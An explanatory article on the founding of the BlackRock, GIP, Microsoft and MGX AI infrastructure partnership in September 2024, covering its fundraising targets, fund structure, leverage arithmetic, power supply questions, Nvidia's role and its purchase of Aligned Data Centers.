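# The founding of the Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership, September 2024

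## The announcement of 17 September 2024 and its four founders

The Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership (GAIIP) is a venture to finance data centres and the power supply they need. Its four founders announced it on 17 September 2024: the American asset manager BlackRock; Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an investment firm that BlackRock was then buying; the software company Microsoft; and MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi had set up that March. They said they would seek $30 billion from investors and that, with borrowing, total investment could reach $100 billion, most of it in the United States.

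The Financial Times broke the story minutes before the founders announced it. Benzinga's *BlackRock and Microsoft plan $30bn fund to invest in AI infrastructure* (2024), a newswire item on the newspaper's report, is timestamped 8:08 pm. Benzinga's item on the founders' press release, *BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners, Microsoft, And MGX Unveil New AI Partnership* (2024), is timestamped 8:26 pm. Neither gives a time zone, but if the times are in UTC, which seems likely, the news broke at about 4:08 pm in New York, just after the stock market closed.

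Those eighteen minutes affected how people described the plan. People briefed on it had told the newspaper about a fund of more than $30 billion. Harshita Mary Varghese's Reuters report *Microsoft and BlackRock plan $30 billion fund to invest in AI infrastructure* relayed that account in a single sentence. Varghese's fuller report after the companies had spoken, *Microsoft, BlackRock to launch $30 billion fund for AI infrastructure*, kept the phrase "more than $30 billion fund" and attributed it to the companies. But in the joint release, which BlackRock (2024) posted on its investor pages, the founders said they would seek $30 billion, without "more than", and never called GAIIP a fund.

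### Data centres, equity and debt

A data centre is a building that houses and runs large computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) says these buildings usually contain servers (the computers that do the work), data storage devices and network equipment. Data centres were already a large industry before the AI boom gathered pace. In 2023, US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 4.4% of the country's total.

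AI needs more and bigger data centres, both to train models and to run them. Training a large model takes more calculation than any one chip can do in a reasonable time, so technology companies link thousands of chips in clusters, as Varghese explained in the fuller Reuters report. The finished model also needs computing power each time somebody uses it. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a very large AI centre draws more than 100 and uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. Older buildings cannot easily house such servers, so operators who want to run them at scale often have to build new data centres.

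The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that rent out computing power over the internet (cloud computing) on the largest scale. They include Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Data centre builders usually raise both equity and debt. Equity is money that investors put in for a share of the ownership. They receive what the asset earns after everyone else is paid, which may be a lot or nothing. Debt is borrowed money, which the owners must repay with interest before they receive anything. The founders of GAIIP said they were seeking "private equity capital", which here means equity raised through private deals and not on a stock exchange. Borrowing to build was already common in the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* notes that several cloud companies use loans to pay for AI infrastructure, and that some experts think this debt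 is adding to the risks in stock and lending markets.

### BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, brought access to money. It reported $11.5 trillion under management in its results for the third quarter of 2024. That money belongs to pension funds, insurers, savers and other clients, and much of it sits in products whose rules fix what BlackRock may buy. Larry Fink, BlackRock's chairman and chief executive, could not simply take $30 billion from it, but he could offer a new investment to clients who already trusted the company with their savings. BlackRock also had connections to many of the companies that would need the buildings, because it holds their shares and bonds. The founders mentioned these corporate relationships in the release.

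GIP brought experience in buying and operating large physical assets, which is a different business from holding a small stake in every company in an index. The firm dates from 2006 and, according to the Associated Press (2024) account of its sale, managed more than $100 billion for clients across energy, transport, water and waste, and digital infrastructure. Its chairman and chief executive, Bayo Ogunlesi, spoke at the launch mostly about electricity and said that the availability of power had become one of the constraints on building data centres.

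BlackRock was already buying GIP when the partnership was announced. On 12 January 2024 it had agreed to pay about $12.5 billion, with $3 billion in cash and the rest in about 12 million BlackRock shares. It was to defer roughly 30% of the price, all in shares, for around five years, a common way to keep a firm's partners from leaving after a sale. According to Axios' *BlackRock gets even bigger, striking $12.5 billion deal for Global Infrastructure Partners* (2024), the deal was apparently the largest purchase ever of a private equity firm, and BlackRock's biggest since it paid $13.5 billion for Barclays Global Investors in 2009.

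On 13 September, four days before the GAIIP announcement, BlackRock (2024) said that it expected to complete its purchase of GIP on 1 October, subject to regulatory approvals, and it did. SiliconANGLE's *BlackRock and Microsoft join forces to invest up to $100B into AI* (2024) described GIP as a company that BlackRock had acquired in January, but BlackRock had only agreed to buy it then. The four founders were still separate parties on 17 September, but two weeks later GIP became BlackRock's infrastructure arm, leaving three. GIP kept its name, and Ogunlesi stayed in charge of a combined business with some 600 staff, more than 300 investments and about $170 billion under management, as BlackRock (2024) announced at the closing.

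The purchase also helps explain why BlackRock wanted GAIIP. It brought BlackRock about $750 million a year in management fees, and BlackRock counted $70 billion of GIP's assets as fee-paying. That is a little over 1% a year, far more than an ordinary index fund charges. BlackRock had paid a great deal for a firm that makes its money by raising and investing infrastructure funds, and it now needed a large project for that firm. According to *BlackRock and Microsoft plan $30bn fund to invest in AI infrastructure*, OODA Loop's summary of the Financial Times report, GAIIP would be GIP's first big fund since it agreed to the sale.

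### Microsoft

The founders described Microsoft's contribution as "funding as well as expertise" but did not give an amount. Microsoft runs data centres around the world and knows from its own experience what an AI developer wants from one.

Microsoft had strong reasons of its own to want more data centres built. It had invested about $13 billion since 2019 in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was reworking its whole product line around AI. The company had said that a lack of chips and data-centre capacity was limiting its ability to serve its AI customers, according to Bloomberg's story on the launch, reprinted by The Edge Malaysia (2024). Microsoft was also already spending heavily by itself. By SiliconANGLE's count, in May and June 2024 alone it had committed $2.2 billion to cloud and AI infrastructure in Malaysia, $3.3 billion to an AI data centre in Wisconsin and $3.2 billion to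 data centres in Sweden.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, argued in the release that the capital spending needed "goes beyond what any single company or government can finance". Smith's company was looking for partners, so his estimate was not neutral, but the three commitments of that spring give it some support. They add up to $8.7 billion, a large sum for two months, and Microsoft remained short of capacity. Outside investment also had a simpler advantage that the founders did not spell out. If other investors own a data centre, a company like Microsoft can rent space in it and spread the cost over years instead of paying up front to build its own. The founders did not say that Microsoft would be a tenant, and they promised that GAIIP would be open to other companies on a non-exclusive basis, but Microsoft stood to gain from more supply either way.

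### MGX

MGX was by far the youngest of the four. The UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the country's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, established a council for AI and advanced technology in January 2024, and that the council announced the creation of MGX on 11 March. Its two founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. MGX is based in Abu Dhabi, although SiliconANGLE placed it in Dubai. Its press contact on the joint release in September still had a Mubadala e-mail address.

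MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who was also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. Its chief executive is Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who came from Mubadala's direct investments business, as The National (2024) reported at the launch. Unnamed people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg in March, in a story carried by The Edge Malaysia, that new capital from Abu Dhabi's government would fund MGX's first deals, while Mubadala and G42 kept their existing holdings. Nothing in the official notices contradicts their account.

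MGX came to GAIIP with capital and the backing of a government that had made AI a national project. It had no record of its own, though in the release the founders pointed to Abu Dhabi's longer history of investing in data centres. Its mandate makes it fairly clear what it wanted in return. MGX was to invest in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, and AI technologies and their applications, and to work through partners abroad. At the first board meeting Al Idrissi spoke of building "an AI-focused investment powerhouse for Abu Dhabi" in partnership with the world's leading AI companies, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*. A venture with Microsoft and the world's largest asset manager fitted that aim very well.

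### Why September 2024

Bloomberg's *Microsoft, BlackRock aim for US$30 billion AI investment with Abu Dhabi’s MGX* quotes Fink as saying that GAIIP had been "months in the making", but does not give the number of months. It cannot have been very many for the partnership in its announced form, because BlackRock had no claim on GIP before January and MGX was not publicly known before March. By late summer BlackRock was close to completing its purchase of GIP, MGX had money and a mandate but had done few large deals, and Microsoft was turning away business because it had too few machines. Each of the other founders could supply something Microsoft lacked, and Microsoft's involvement showed investors that the demand was real.

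Fink also said of raising the capital, "We don't believe it will be a difficult task." He said pension funds and insurers were eager for long-term infrastructure investments of this kind. These institutions have to make payments decades from now and like assets that produce income over a similar period. Because BlackRock would do much of the fundraising, Fink was also promoting the partnership to investors when he made this forecast.

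The same Bloomberg story reported that Microsoft had also been talking with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was working on a separate plan to bring investors and technology companies together to expand computing for AI. The story offers no evidence that GAIIP was an attempt to get ahead of Altman, and Microsoft's part in both sets of talks counts against that reading. More likely, the shortage had become obvious enough that several groups were trying to get outside investors to pay for the buildings at the same time.

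Smith said the founders had also discussed the plans with American lawmakers and regulators before the announcement, but he gave no details of those discussions. Talking to them beforehand was prudent, because one of the four founders was a foreign state's investment company chaired by a national security adviser, and the plan was to put its money into American computing and power. The press release also suggests attention to Washington's concerns, with a line about American competitiveness in AI directly under the title.

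### What the founders committed themselves to

Strictly speaking, the founders announced very little. In the central sentence of the release, GAIIP would "initially seek to unlock" $30 billion "over time", which would then mobilise "up to" $100 billion in "total investment potential". Each quoted phrase is a qualification. The founders announced that they meant to raise and invest money, but not that they had raised any. No founder named a sum that it would put in itself, and the release mentions no outside investor, data centre purchase, building site or deadline.

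BlackRock's notice about GIP four days earlier, which concerned a deal the parties had already agreed, gave a closing date and set out how the merger would proceed, down to the section of Delaware company law. The GAIIP release contains no such details. It ends with a warning that its forward-looking statements might not come true, including those about the "anticipated timing, consummation and expected benefits of the GAIIP". American listed companies attach such warnings to almost everything, so its inclusion means little by itself, but it was accurate to describe even the partnership's completion as an expectation.

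The $30 billion and $100 billion figures were targets on the day of the announcement, so it was premature to call the partnership a "$100 billion fund". The announcement could still help with fundraising, because investors in private funds commonly want to know who else is investing before they commit, and the four founders were well known.

The founders renamed the venture the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) on 19 March 2025, when the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company xAI joined. In its release that day, six months after the launch, BlackRock (2025) still described the $30 billion as a sum the partnership would "initially seek to unlock".

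## How $30 billion of equity could become $100 billion of investment

The announced $100 billion included the $30 billion of equity, so the founders hoped to borrow as much as $70 billion. The borrowing depended on the equity, because lenders rarely finance a building unless someone else has put in money and would lose it first.

### What the two figures meant

In its release, BlackRock said the partnership would "initially" seek to "unlock" $30 billion of equity "over time" from investors, asset owners (institutions such as pension funds that invest their own money) and companies. The $30 billion was a first goal, which the founders could later increase, and they set no deadline for reaching it. "Unlocking" the money meant persuading others to invest, and the founders named those others only by type.

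The founders promised even less about the $100 billion. "Up to" made it a maximum, and "total investment potential" described what the partnership could buy if it raised all the equity and lenders supplied all the debt the founders hoped for. The founders named no lenders. If banks and insurers had only matched the $30 billion of equity, the partnership could have bought $60 billion of assets. The founders nonetheless put the $100 billion, not the $30 billion, in the line under the release's title.

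The Financial Times, as excerpted by OODA Loop, said the partnership was seeking "up to" $30 billion in equity, while Reuters reports said "more than" $30 billion. The founders' own wording presented the figure as neither a maximum nor a minimum, and Fink was still calling it an "initial target" on a results call in January 2026, according to AlphaStreet's *BlackRock, Inc (BLK) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

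### How an infrastructure fund works

The founders have raised money much as a private infrastructure fund does. A general partner manages such a fund and decides what to buy. It usually charges a yearly fee and takes a share of the profits once investors have earned an agreed return. It is also legally liable for the fund's debts, so a manager normally sets up a separate company to act as general partner.

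Most of the money comes from limited partners, who have no vote on individual purchases and can lose no more than they put in. Their average infrastructure mandate was $128 million in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Growing threat of AI disruption boosts private infrastructure fundraising* (2026). At that size, a fund would need more than 230 mandates to reach $30 billion. A manager with such a large target therefore starts by looking for anchor investors, large early investors whose commitments help attract the rest.

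Each limited partner signs a commitment, a binding promise to pay up to a stated sum when the general partner asks for it. Once the general partner has enough commitments, it holds a first closing, where those investors formally enter the fund. It admits others at later closings. In June 2026, for example, Goldman Sachs announced the first close of its fund West Street Infrastructure Partners V, which had secured over $3 billion of its $4 billion target in less than six months (Goldman Sachs, 2026). About 80% of those commitments came from investors in Goldman's earlier funds.

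When the general partner finds something to buy, it calls capital, and each limited partner sends its share. A fund can therefore have "raised" billions of dollars while holding very little cash.

The fund usually puts each data centre, or each data-centre business, into its own company, which borrows against its buildings and the rent its tenants have agreed to pay. If the company cannot repay, its lenders can take the buildings but generally have no claim on the fund's other assets.

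The $70 billion of debt would have to come from many separate loans, each from a lender who had looked at a particular site, its power supply and its tenant. The partnership had no sites to show lenders in September 2024, so its founders could not have promised the debt, however confident they were in the plan.

The general partner, or the firm behind it, normally invests some of its own money alongside its clients' money, and clients like to know how much. IPE Real Assets reported, from a pension fund's board papers, that Blackstone had committed 2.5% of its large infrastructure fund, up to $500 million. At 2.5%, the founders' share of $30 billion would be $750 million. They may have invested far more, but they still haven't disclosed a figure.

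### Founders and general partners

Press reports disagreed about who would manage the money. Varghese wrote for Reuters that MGX would be a general partner. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that MGX and Microsoft would both be general partners and that BlackRock would run the venture through GIP. In the release, the companies called themselves founders and did not name a general partner.

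The difference matters most for MGX. As a limited partner, MGX would supply money and wait for its return. As a general partner, it would help choose which American data centres and power plants to buy, which would give an Abu Dhabi state investor some control over them. American officials who review foreign investment pay close attention to such control.

Microsoft would have a conflict of interest if it both helped to manage the partnership and leased buildings from it. A general partner should want tenants to pay high rents, because the rent goes to the investors it works for, but Microsoft rents a great deal of data-centre space and would want low rents. The other investors would need rules to keep Microsoft out of decisions about its own leases. The conflict would be much milder if Microsoft had only invested money.

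The trade press used the term "general partner" loosely, so the early reports are weak evidence. When Nvidia and xAI joined in March 2025, Infrastructure Investor's *Nvidia and xAI join GIP’s $30bn AI Infrastructure Partnership* described them as general partners too. Three months later BlackRock (2025) called both of them technology partners, as it did the network-equipment maker Cisco. The term "founder" has also been used loosely. In October 2025 the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) listed Nvidia among the founders of AIP, as the partnership was by then called, although Nvidia had only offered its expertise in September 2024.

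GIP clearly does much of the managing. AIP's chief executive, Will Brilliant, is also GIP's global head of digital infrastructure, according to an August release from BlackRock (2026). Most likely GIP acts as the manager in the ordinary sense, and the other founders have some say over strategy or large purchases. The partnership agreement would set out how much, but private funds seldom publish those agreements.

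### What borrowing does to the owners' returns

With $30 billion of equity and $70 billion of debt, the partnership would owe $2.33 for every dollar its investors had put in. Borrowing to buy more than the equity alone could pay for is called leverage. It raises the owners' return when an asset earns more than the loan costs, and lowers it when the asset earns less.

A hypothetical data centre costs $1 billion. Its owners put in $300 million and borrow $700 million at 5.5%, so they pay $38.5 million a year in interest. If the building earns 8%, or $80 million a year, after running costs, the owners keep $41.5 million, a return of about 13.8% on their $300 million. If they had paid for the whole building themselves, they would have made 8%.

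Suppose it earns only 4%, because part of it is empty or the tenant negotiated a low rent. Income falls by half, to $40 million, but the interest does not change, so the owners keep $1.5 million, a return of 0.5%.

The general rule is short:

return on equity = return on the asset + (debt ÷ equity) × (return on the asset − interest rate)

At this level of borrowing, each percentage point the building earns above the interest rate adds 2.33 points to the owners' return, and each point below it subtracts the same amount. If the building earns exactly 5.5%, the owners also earn 5.5%, the same as they would without borrowing.

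Leverage also magnifies the owners' losses when the building's value falls. If the price falls by 15%, they lose half of their equity. If it falls by 30%, to $700 million, the building is worth exactly what they owe and their equity is gone, though the lenders could still recover everything. The price might fall that far if a large tenant left, or if new chips needed more power and cooling than the building could provide. A long lease with a financially strong tenant protects the owners from much of this risk, so lenders care a good deal about leases.

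A rate of 5.5% was plausible in September 2024, when the US government was paying less than 4% to borrow for ten years. By October 2026 it was paying more than 5%, according to AlphaSense's *BlackRock Inc Earnings*, a summary of BlackRock's third-quarter results call. On the previous call, in July, Fink said that insurers could earn 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points above Treasury bonds on the private debt they were buying, according to StatementDog's transcript, *貝萊德 (BLK) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Borrowers pay that return, so a data-centre owner might now pay between 6.5% and 8.5%.

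| Interest rate on the $700 million | Owners' return if the building earns 8% | Owners' return if it earns 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| 6.5% | 11.5% | −1.8% |
| 8.5% | 6.8% | −6.5% |

At 8.5%, the owners of the better building would do worse with the loan than without it. They would then have good reason to borrow less, and $30 billion of equity would no longer stretch to $100 billion. Higher rents could make up for dearer loans, and with data centres in short supply owners may well be able to charge them. (The example also leaves out taxes, fees and repayment of the loan itself, all of which reduce what the owners receive in cash.)

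Lenders are still willing to finance infrastructure. Fink said on the same July call that BlackRock was working on very large infrastructure financings in which the debt was "even much larger" than the equity. He was speaking of BlackRock's infrastructure business in general and gave no ratio, but a plan with more than twice as much debt as equity does not look unusual compared with those deals.

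### How the fundraising has gone

Fink predicted at the launch that raising the money would not be difficult, but BlackRock did not announce the first outside anchor investor until eight and a half months later. On 3 June 2025 it said that the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, would join as the "first non-founder financial anchor investor". The phrase implies that at least one founder was already an anchor investor, and MGX is the obvious candidate. BlackRock did not say how much Kuwait had committed.

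Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, followed within days. Asia Asset Management's *Singapore’s Temasek, Kuwait wealth fund join AI infrastructure investment group* (2025) reported that Raj Rao, GIP's president, announced its entry at BlackRock's investor day on 12 June. Temasek gave no financial details either, according to Profit's *Singapore’s Temasek joins Microsoft and BlackRock-backed AI investment group* (2025).

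AIP held its first closing in October 2025, thirteen months after the launch, according to Ropes & Gray, the law firm that advised Temasek. AIP and its partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers in the same month. The timing suggests that investors committed more readily once they could see what the partnership planned to buy, but GIP may simply have arranged the two events together.

The only total came on 15 January 2026, when Fink said on the results call that AIP had raised "over 12.5 billion from partnership founders and clients". That was about 42% of the target, sixteen months after the launch. It included the founders' money, which is fair because the original wording covered equity from investors and companies without excluding the founders. But Fink did not give the split, and his 2024 forecast was mainly about outsiders. If the founders had supplied half, for instance, everyone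 else would have committed about $6.25 billion, or 21% of the target.

The $12.5 billion is a large sum, four times what Goldman Sachs announced at its first close, but the pace looks less impressive compared with the market at the time. S&P Global reported that investors committed a record $250.7 billion to private infrastructure funds in 2025, up from $98.8 billion the year before. One of the three largest funds to close that year was GIP's own fifth flagship fund, which passed its $25 billion target in July. The same managers were raising this larger sum from similar investors while AIP was still working towards its first closing.

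By June 2026, MGX had also raised close to $50 billion on its own for a separate AI fund, as Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. That fund offers investors something different from AIP, because it buys stakes in AI companies and chip makers as well as data centres. Still, its fundraising shows that a shortage of money for AI was not what held AIP back.

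Concentration is a more likely obstacle. GIP's flagship fund spreads its money over several industries, whereas AIP asks investors to put a large sum into one. Many already had plenty of exposure to that industry. Brent Burnett of the investment firm Hamilton Lane told S&P Global that digital infrastructure had grown from 5% of a typical global infrastructure fund to 25–30% within a decade, and warned investors to watch how much of it they held. A pension fund that liked data centres could still decide it owned enough of them. AIP was also new, so unlike Goldman Sachs, it could not return to investors from an earlier fund of its own.

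Fink's forecast was therefore too optimistic about speed, at least up to January 2026. But he had set no date, and the partnership has hardly failed, since it has raised $12.5 billion. Fink also said in January that BlackRock had not included AIP in its financial projections when it bought GIP, so slow progress did not weaken the case for that purchase.

AIP first invested in July 2026, twenty-two months after the launch, when it and its partners completed the purchase of Aligned at a value of $40 billion including debt, as Rahman (2026) reported in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*. The $12.5 billion raised by January could have covered a purchase of roughly that size, since it would support about $42 billion of assets at the founders' planned ratio of debt to equity. AIP did not have to provide all the equity, because MGX and GIP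 invested alongside it.

BlackRock has not announced a newer total. In its August 2026 release, it still wrote that AIP "aims to mobilize" $30 billion of equity. In October, Fink told analysts that BlackRock had raised $68 billion across all its private-market businesses in twelve months and that AIP had made its first investment, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *BlackRock's $68 billion private markets raise signals a fee model shift* (2026). AlphaSense's summary of the same call gives no separate figure for AIP. On the January count, the partnership still had about $17.5 billion to raise.

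## What the partnership would build, where, and Nvidia's part in it

The founders planned to spend the money on "new and expanded data centers" and on energy infrastructure to "create new sources of power for these facilities". BlackRock's founding release gives no split between the two. "Expanded" allowed the partnership to add to sites that already had land, permits and a power line, which is usually quicker than building on a new site. "New sources of power" suggests generating plants, but the founders did not name a technology.

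### Why the founders included power

A data centre can't earn rent without electricity, but its owners still owe interest on the money they borrowed to build it. Less than three weeks before the launch, large new customers in northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, faced waits of up to seven years to connect to the grid. Dominion Energy, the local utility, had been taking three to four years and now expected to take one to three years longer, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024).

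The longer wait applied only to sites that needed more than 100 megawatts, a threshold that very large AI data centres exceed. Dominion also exempted projects that it had already evaluated, which made an existing place in the queue more valuable. Joe Woomer, a Dominion executive, said the delay had been the "reality for some time", Axios (2024) reported. Between July and December 2024, the data-centre capacity that Dominion had under contract in Virginia rose from 21.4 to 40.2 gigawatts (GW), according to Bloomberg Law's *Dominion Sees Data Center Power Demand Almost Double in Virginia* (2025). Those totals include preliminary projects, some of which developers may never build.

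Ogunlesi, GIP's chairman, was more concerned with a shortage of power stations than with the queue for grid connections. In Bloomberg's *BlackRock, Microsoft to raise US$30 billion for AI investments*, he said that American power generation "has not been growing dramatically" and that "we" would have to develop renewable plants much faster. But a developer can wait years for a substation even in a region with plenty of power stations, and a distant wind farm does not shorten that wait. A plant next to the data centre can help with both generation and connections, because less of its power has to cross the grid.

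Essaid's *MGX, AIP and BlackRock’s GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres* quotes MGX's chief executive, Al Idrissi, as saying in October 2025 that AIP's partners were working on generating capacity "captive to these data centres", so that consumers would not face higher prices or shortages. Al Idrissi expected the world to have 170 to 180 GW of data centres by 2030, and said they would need 200 to 220 GW of power.

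### Sustainable power and the climate objection

At the launch, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the partnership would help to power the new infrastructure "in a sustainable way", and the release credited the founders with "decarbonization investment capabilities". The founders did not set an emissions target or a minimum share of renewable power, and they did not rule out gas. Ogunlesi's remark about renewable plants was not clearly a promise, because by "we" he may have meant the whole country.

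Semafor's *BlackRock and Microsoft prepare to launch $30B artificial intelligence investment fund* (2024), published the week of the launch, listed several reasons environmental critics had to doubt that AI could grow this fast cleanly. One study had estimated that the AI industry could use as much energy as the Netherlands by 2027. Microsoft had linked its rising emissions to AI. Some of those emissions may have come from the carbon-intensive materials used in data centres, and switching to clean electricity would not remove them. On the day GAIIP was announced, Google said it would redesign a planned $200 million data centre in Chile after local residents and environmentalists opposed it.

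The effect on other power plants is harder for investors to address. Bloomberg's launch story reported that energy companies were delaying the retirement of coal and gas plants to meet the new demand. If demand grows faster than the clean supply, a data centre can buy all its electricity from a solar farm and still help to keep a coal plant open. The founders' best reply would have been to pay for enough new clean generation to cover what their buildings used. They came close with the phrase "new sources of power", but they never said the sources would be clean.

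In March 2025, GE Vernova, which makes turbines and other power equipment, and NextEra Energy, a large American power company, agreed to collaborate with the partnership. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, wanted renewables and batteries first, with gas and nuclear plants to follow. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, spoke of "gas, nuclear, wind and more", according to BlackRock's release. That release referred to "diverse energy solutions" and left out the words "sustainable" and "decarbonization", which had both been in the September release.

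Both executives were describing what their own companies offer, so their remarks do not prove that AIP had decided to build gas plants. GE Vernova would help with supply-chain planning, but the companies announced no power station, quantity of electricity or price. Still, by March, anyone who had taken the launch as a promise of renewable power had good reason to doubt that reading.

### Which countries the founders had in mind

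The founders said they would invest "chiefly in the United States" and put the rest into "U.S. partner countries". "Chiefly" suggests more than half, though they gave no percentage. "Partner country" has no settled meaning and could refer to military allies, countries with a trade agreement, or any government on good terms with Washington at the time. The loose term suited the partnership because it did not yet know what it would buy.

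In its March 2025 release, BlackRock instead wrote that AIP would focus mainly on the United States "as well as OECD and U.S. partner countries". The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of mostly rich democracies with a published list of members, so readers could easily check which countries it included. The new wording put less emphasis on the United States because, read literally, it included all three groups of countries in the primary focus and no longer described foreign investment as what was left over. The founders may not have intended any change, and neither version bound them to a fixed American share.

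### Open architecture and Microsoft's position

The founders called the partnership an open architecture, a computing term for a design that other companies can build on or connect to. They promised "full access on a non-exclusive basis" to a range of partners and companies, but did not explain what the access was to. The most natural reading is that Amazon or a smaller AI company could rent the buildings as well as Microsoft.

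That is a fairly modest promise. Non-exclusive access does not guarantee equal rents or an equal chance at the next available building. Microsoft could take most of the space without breaking the promise. "Full access" cannot be literally true of data centres, because a tenant that leases a whole building keeps everyone else out.

Al Idrissi was more direct about the tenants in 2025, when he told Essaid that Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia brought "the technology expertise and the offtake". Offtake means a commitment to buy what a project produces, and he also called the three companies end users of the infrastructure. Microsoft was thus a founder and, in the view of another founder, an expected customer. That might make Microsoft's competitors uncomfortable, because before renting they would want to know that Microsoft could not see their expansion plans or influence their rents. The term "open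 architecture" does not rule out either possibility.

### Nvidia's role

Nvidia was not one of the four founders in September 2024. The release listed it separately, as a company that would support them with its expertise, and nobody said that it would put in money. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said Nvidia would help the partnership and the companies it bought with "the design and integration of AI factories", Nvidia's name for data centres designed around AI computing.

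On 19 March 2025 Nvidia joined the partnership and continued as its technical adviser. Data Center Dynamics noted that the terms of any investment by Nvidia or xAI were undisclosed, so it is unclear whether either company invested. In June, MGX, BlackRock, GIP and Microsoft, but not Nvidia, announced Kuwait's entry (BlackRock, 2025). Verdict accordingly described the partnership as formed by those four, and Chief Investment Officer's *Kuwait Investment Authority Joins AI Infra Partnership With BlackRock, Microsoft* listed Nvidia among the partners added later.

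In October, Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025), the joint release on AIP's first purchase, stated that five companies established the partnership in September 2024, with Nvidia as the fifth. Ropes & Gray (2026) repeated the five-company list, but the founding release contradicts it. Perhaps the partners began calling Nvidia a founder retroactively, when it joined or committed money. A Chinese account of AIP's later dealings, 金融界's *传贝莱德(BLK.US)与IFM接近敲定250亿美元收购Stack亚太数据中心* (2026), names GIP, Microsoft and MGX as the founders and calls Nvidia an investor.

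Nvidia's role as adviser creates an indirect conflict of interest, because it also sells the chips that go into these buildings. A data-centre landlord usually provides the building, power and cooling, while the tenant chooses and pays for the servers, so Nvidia would not be telling AIP to buy its chips. But it could influence how much power each cabinet of servers can draw, how the building cools them and how the network cables run. A hall designed around Nvidia's equipment might suit a rival's chips less well, which would be awkward for a partnership that had promised an open architecture.

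AIP's investors still have good reason to want this advice. Nvidia knows what its next chips will need before almost anyone else does, and a building has to last through several generations of them. As long as most AI developers use Nvidia's chips, a data hall that suits those chips should also be easy to rent out.

The interests of Nvidia and the investors differ more over how much to build. Nvidia can sell chips for a new data centre even if the building later earns its owners a poor return. AIP would be wise to listen to Nvidia about design but get a second opinion on whether a project is worth building. Meta (2026) disclosed that BlackRock's funds used technical advisers from outside the chip industry, including the consultancy Turner & Townsend, on a Texas project in 2026. AIP could do the same. The conflict is milder if Nvidia has invested a large sum of its own, because it then shares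 in any losses.

### What the founders left open

The founders named no sites, set no timetable, and did not say how many megawatts they hoped to build or who would rent them. They also set no conditions on how tenants could use the computing power. This is normal for a landlord, since a cloud company that leases a data centre decides which customers and AI models to run there, within the law and its lease. But the founders had made large claims about the social benefits of their investments. Sheikh Tahnoon, MGX's chairman, said they would secure a "more sustainable, prosperous and equitable future". The announced plan gave the partnership no way to hold tenants to that goal.

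### The first purchase: Aligned Data Centers

On 15 October 2025, AIP, MGX and GIP agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company that develops and runs data centres. The sellers were funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management and their co-investors. Al Idrissi told Essaid that all the hyperscalers were Aligned's customers and together made up more than 80% of its business. If so, Microsoft and its main competitors were already renting from the company that Microsoft's partnership was about to buy, which is consistent with the promise of non-exclusive access. When the buyers completed the purchase on 21 July 2026, they said that Aligned would keep its "operational independence".

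By then Aligned had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 GW of "operational and planned capacity", according to Aligned Data Centers (2026). The total had been just over 5 GW when the buyers announced the deal nine months earlier. Aligned did not say how much of the 6.4 GW was already running.

The purchase did not by itself add any capacity. The buyers paid the previous owners for an existing company, so most of the $40 billion price is better described as paying for a change of ownership. Aligned had already expanded without AIP, growing under those owners from two sites and 85 megawatts in 2018 (Macquarie Asset Management, 2026). Whether the deal counts as an investment in "new and expanded" data centres depends on what the buyers do next. They committed another $5 billion for growth at the closing, and Aligned has broken ground on a 540-megawatt campus in northwest Texas and a 2 GW campus at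 Shippingport, a former energy site. If AIP's money lets Aligned finish such projects sooner, or build ones it could not otherwise have afforded, the deal will have added capacity.

Northern Virginia is one of Aligned's main regions, and Dominion had exempted projects it had already evaluated from its longer wait. If Aligned had any such projects, the buyers acquired their places in the queue along with the buildings, an advantage a new company would not have had.

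The $40 billion price was Aligned's enterprise value, which includes its net debt, so AIP spent less than that. The three buyers have not disclosed how they split the equity. If, purely for illustration, half the value was debt and the buyers divided the rest equally, AIP would have paid about $6.7 billion. Press accounts often attribute the full amount to AIP, as 金融界 did in describing the deal as AIP's $40 billion purchase. Dina (2026), in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*, called it the largest data-centre acquisition on record, a ranking based on Aligned's value rather than AIP's contribution.

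Aligned mostly fits the founders' description of where they would invest. It lists six U.S. regions and three Latin American locations: São Paulo in Brazil, Querétaro in Mexico and Santiago in Chile. Mexico and Chile belong to the OECD, but Brazil was not a member when the buyers announced the deal, so São Paulo qualifies only if Brazil counts as a "U.S. partner country".

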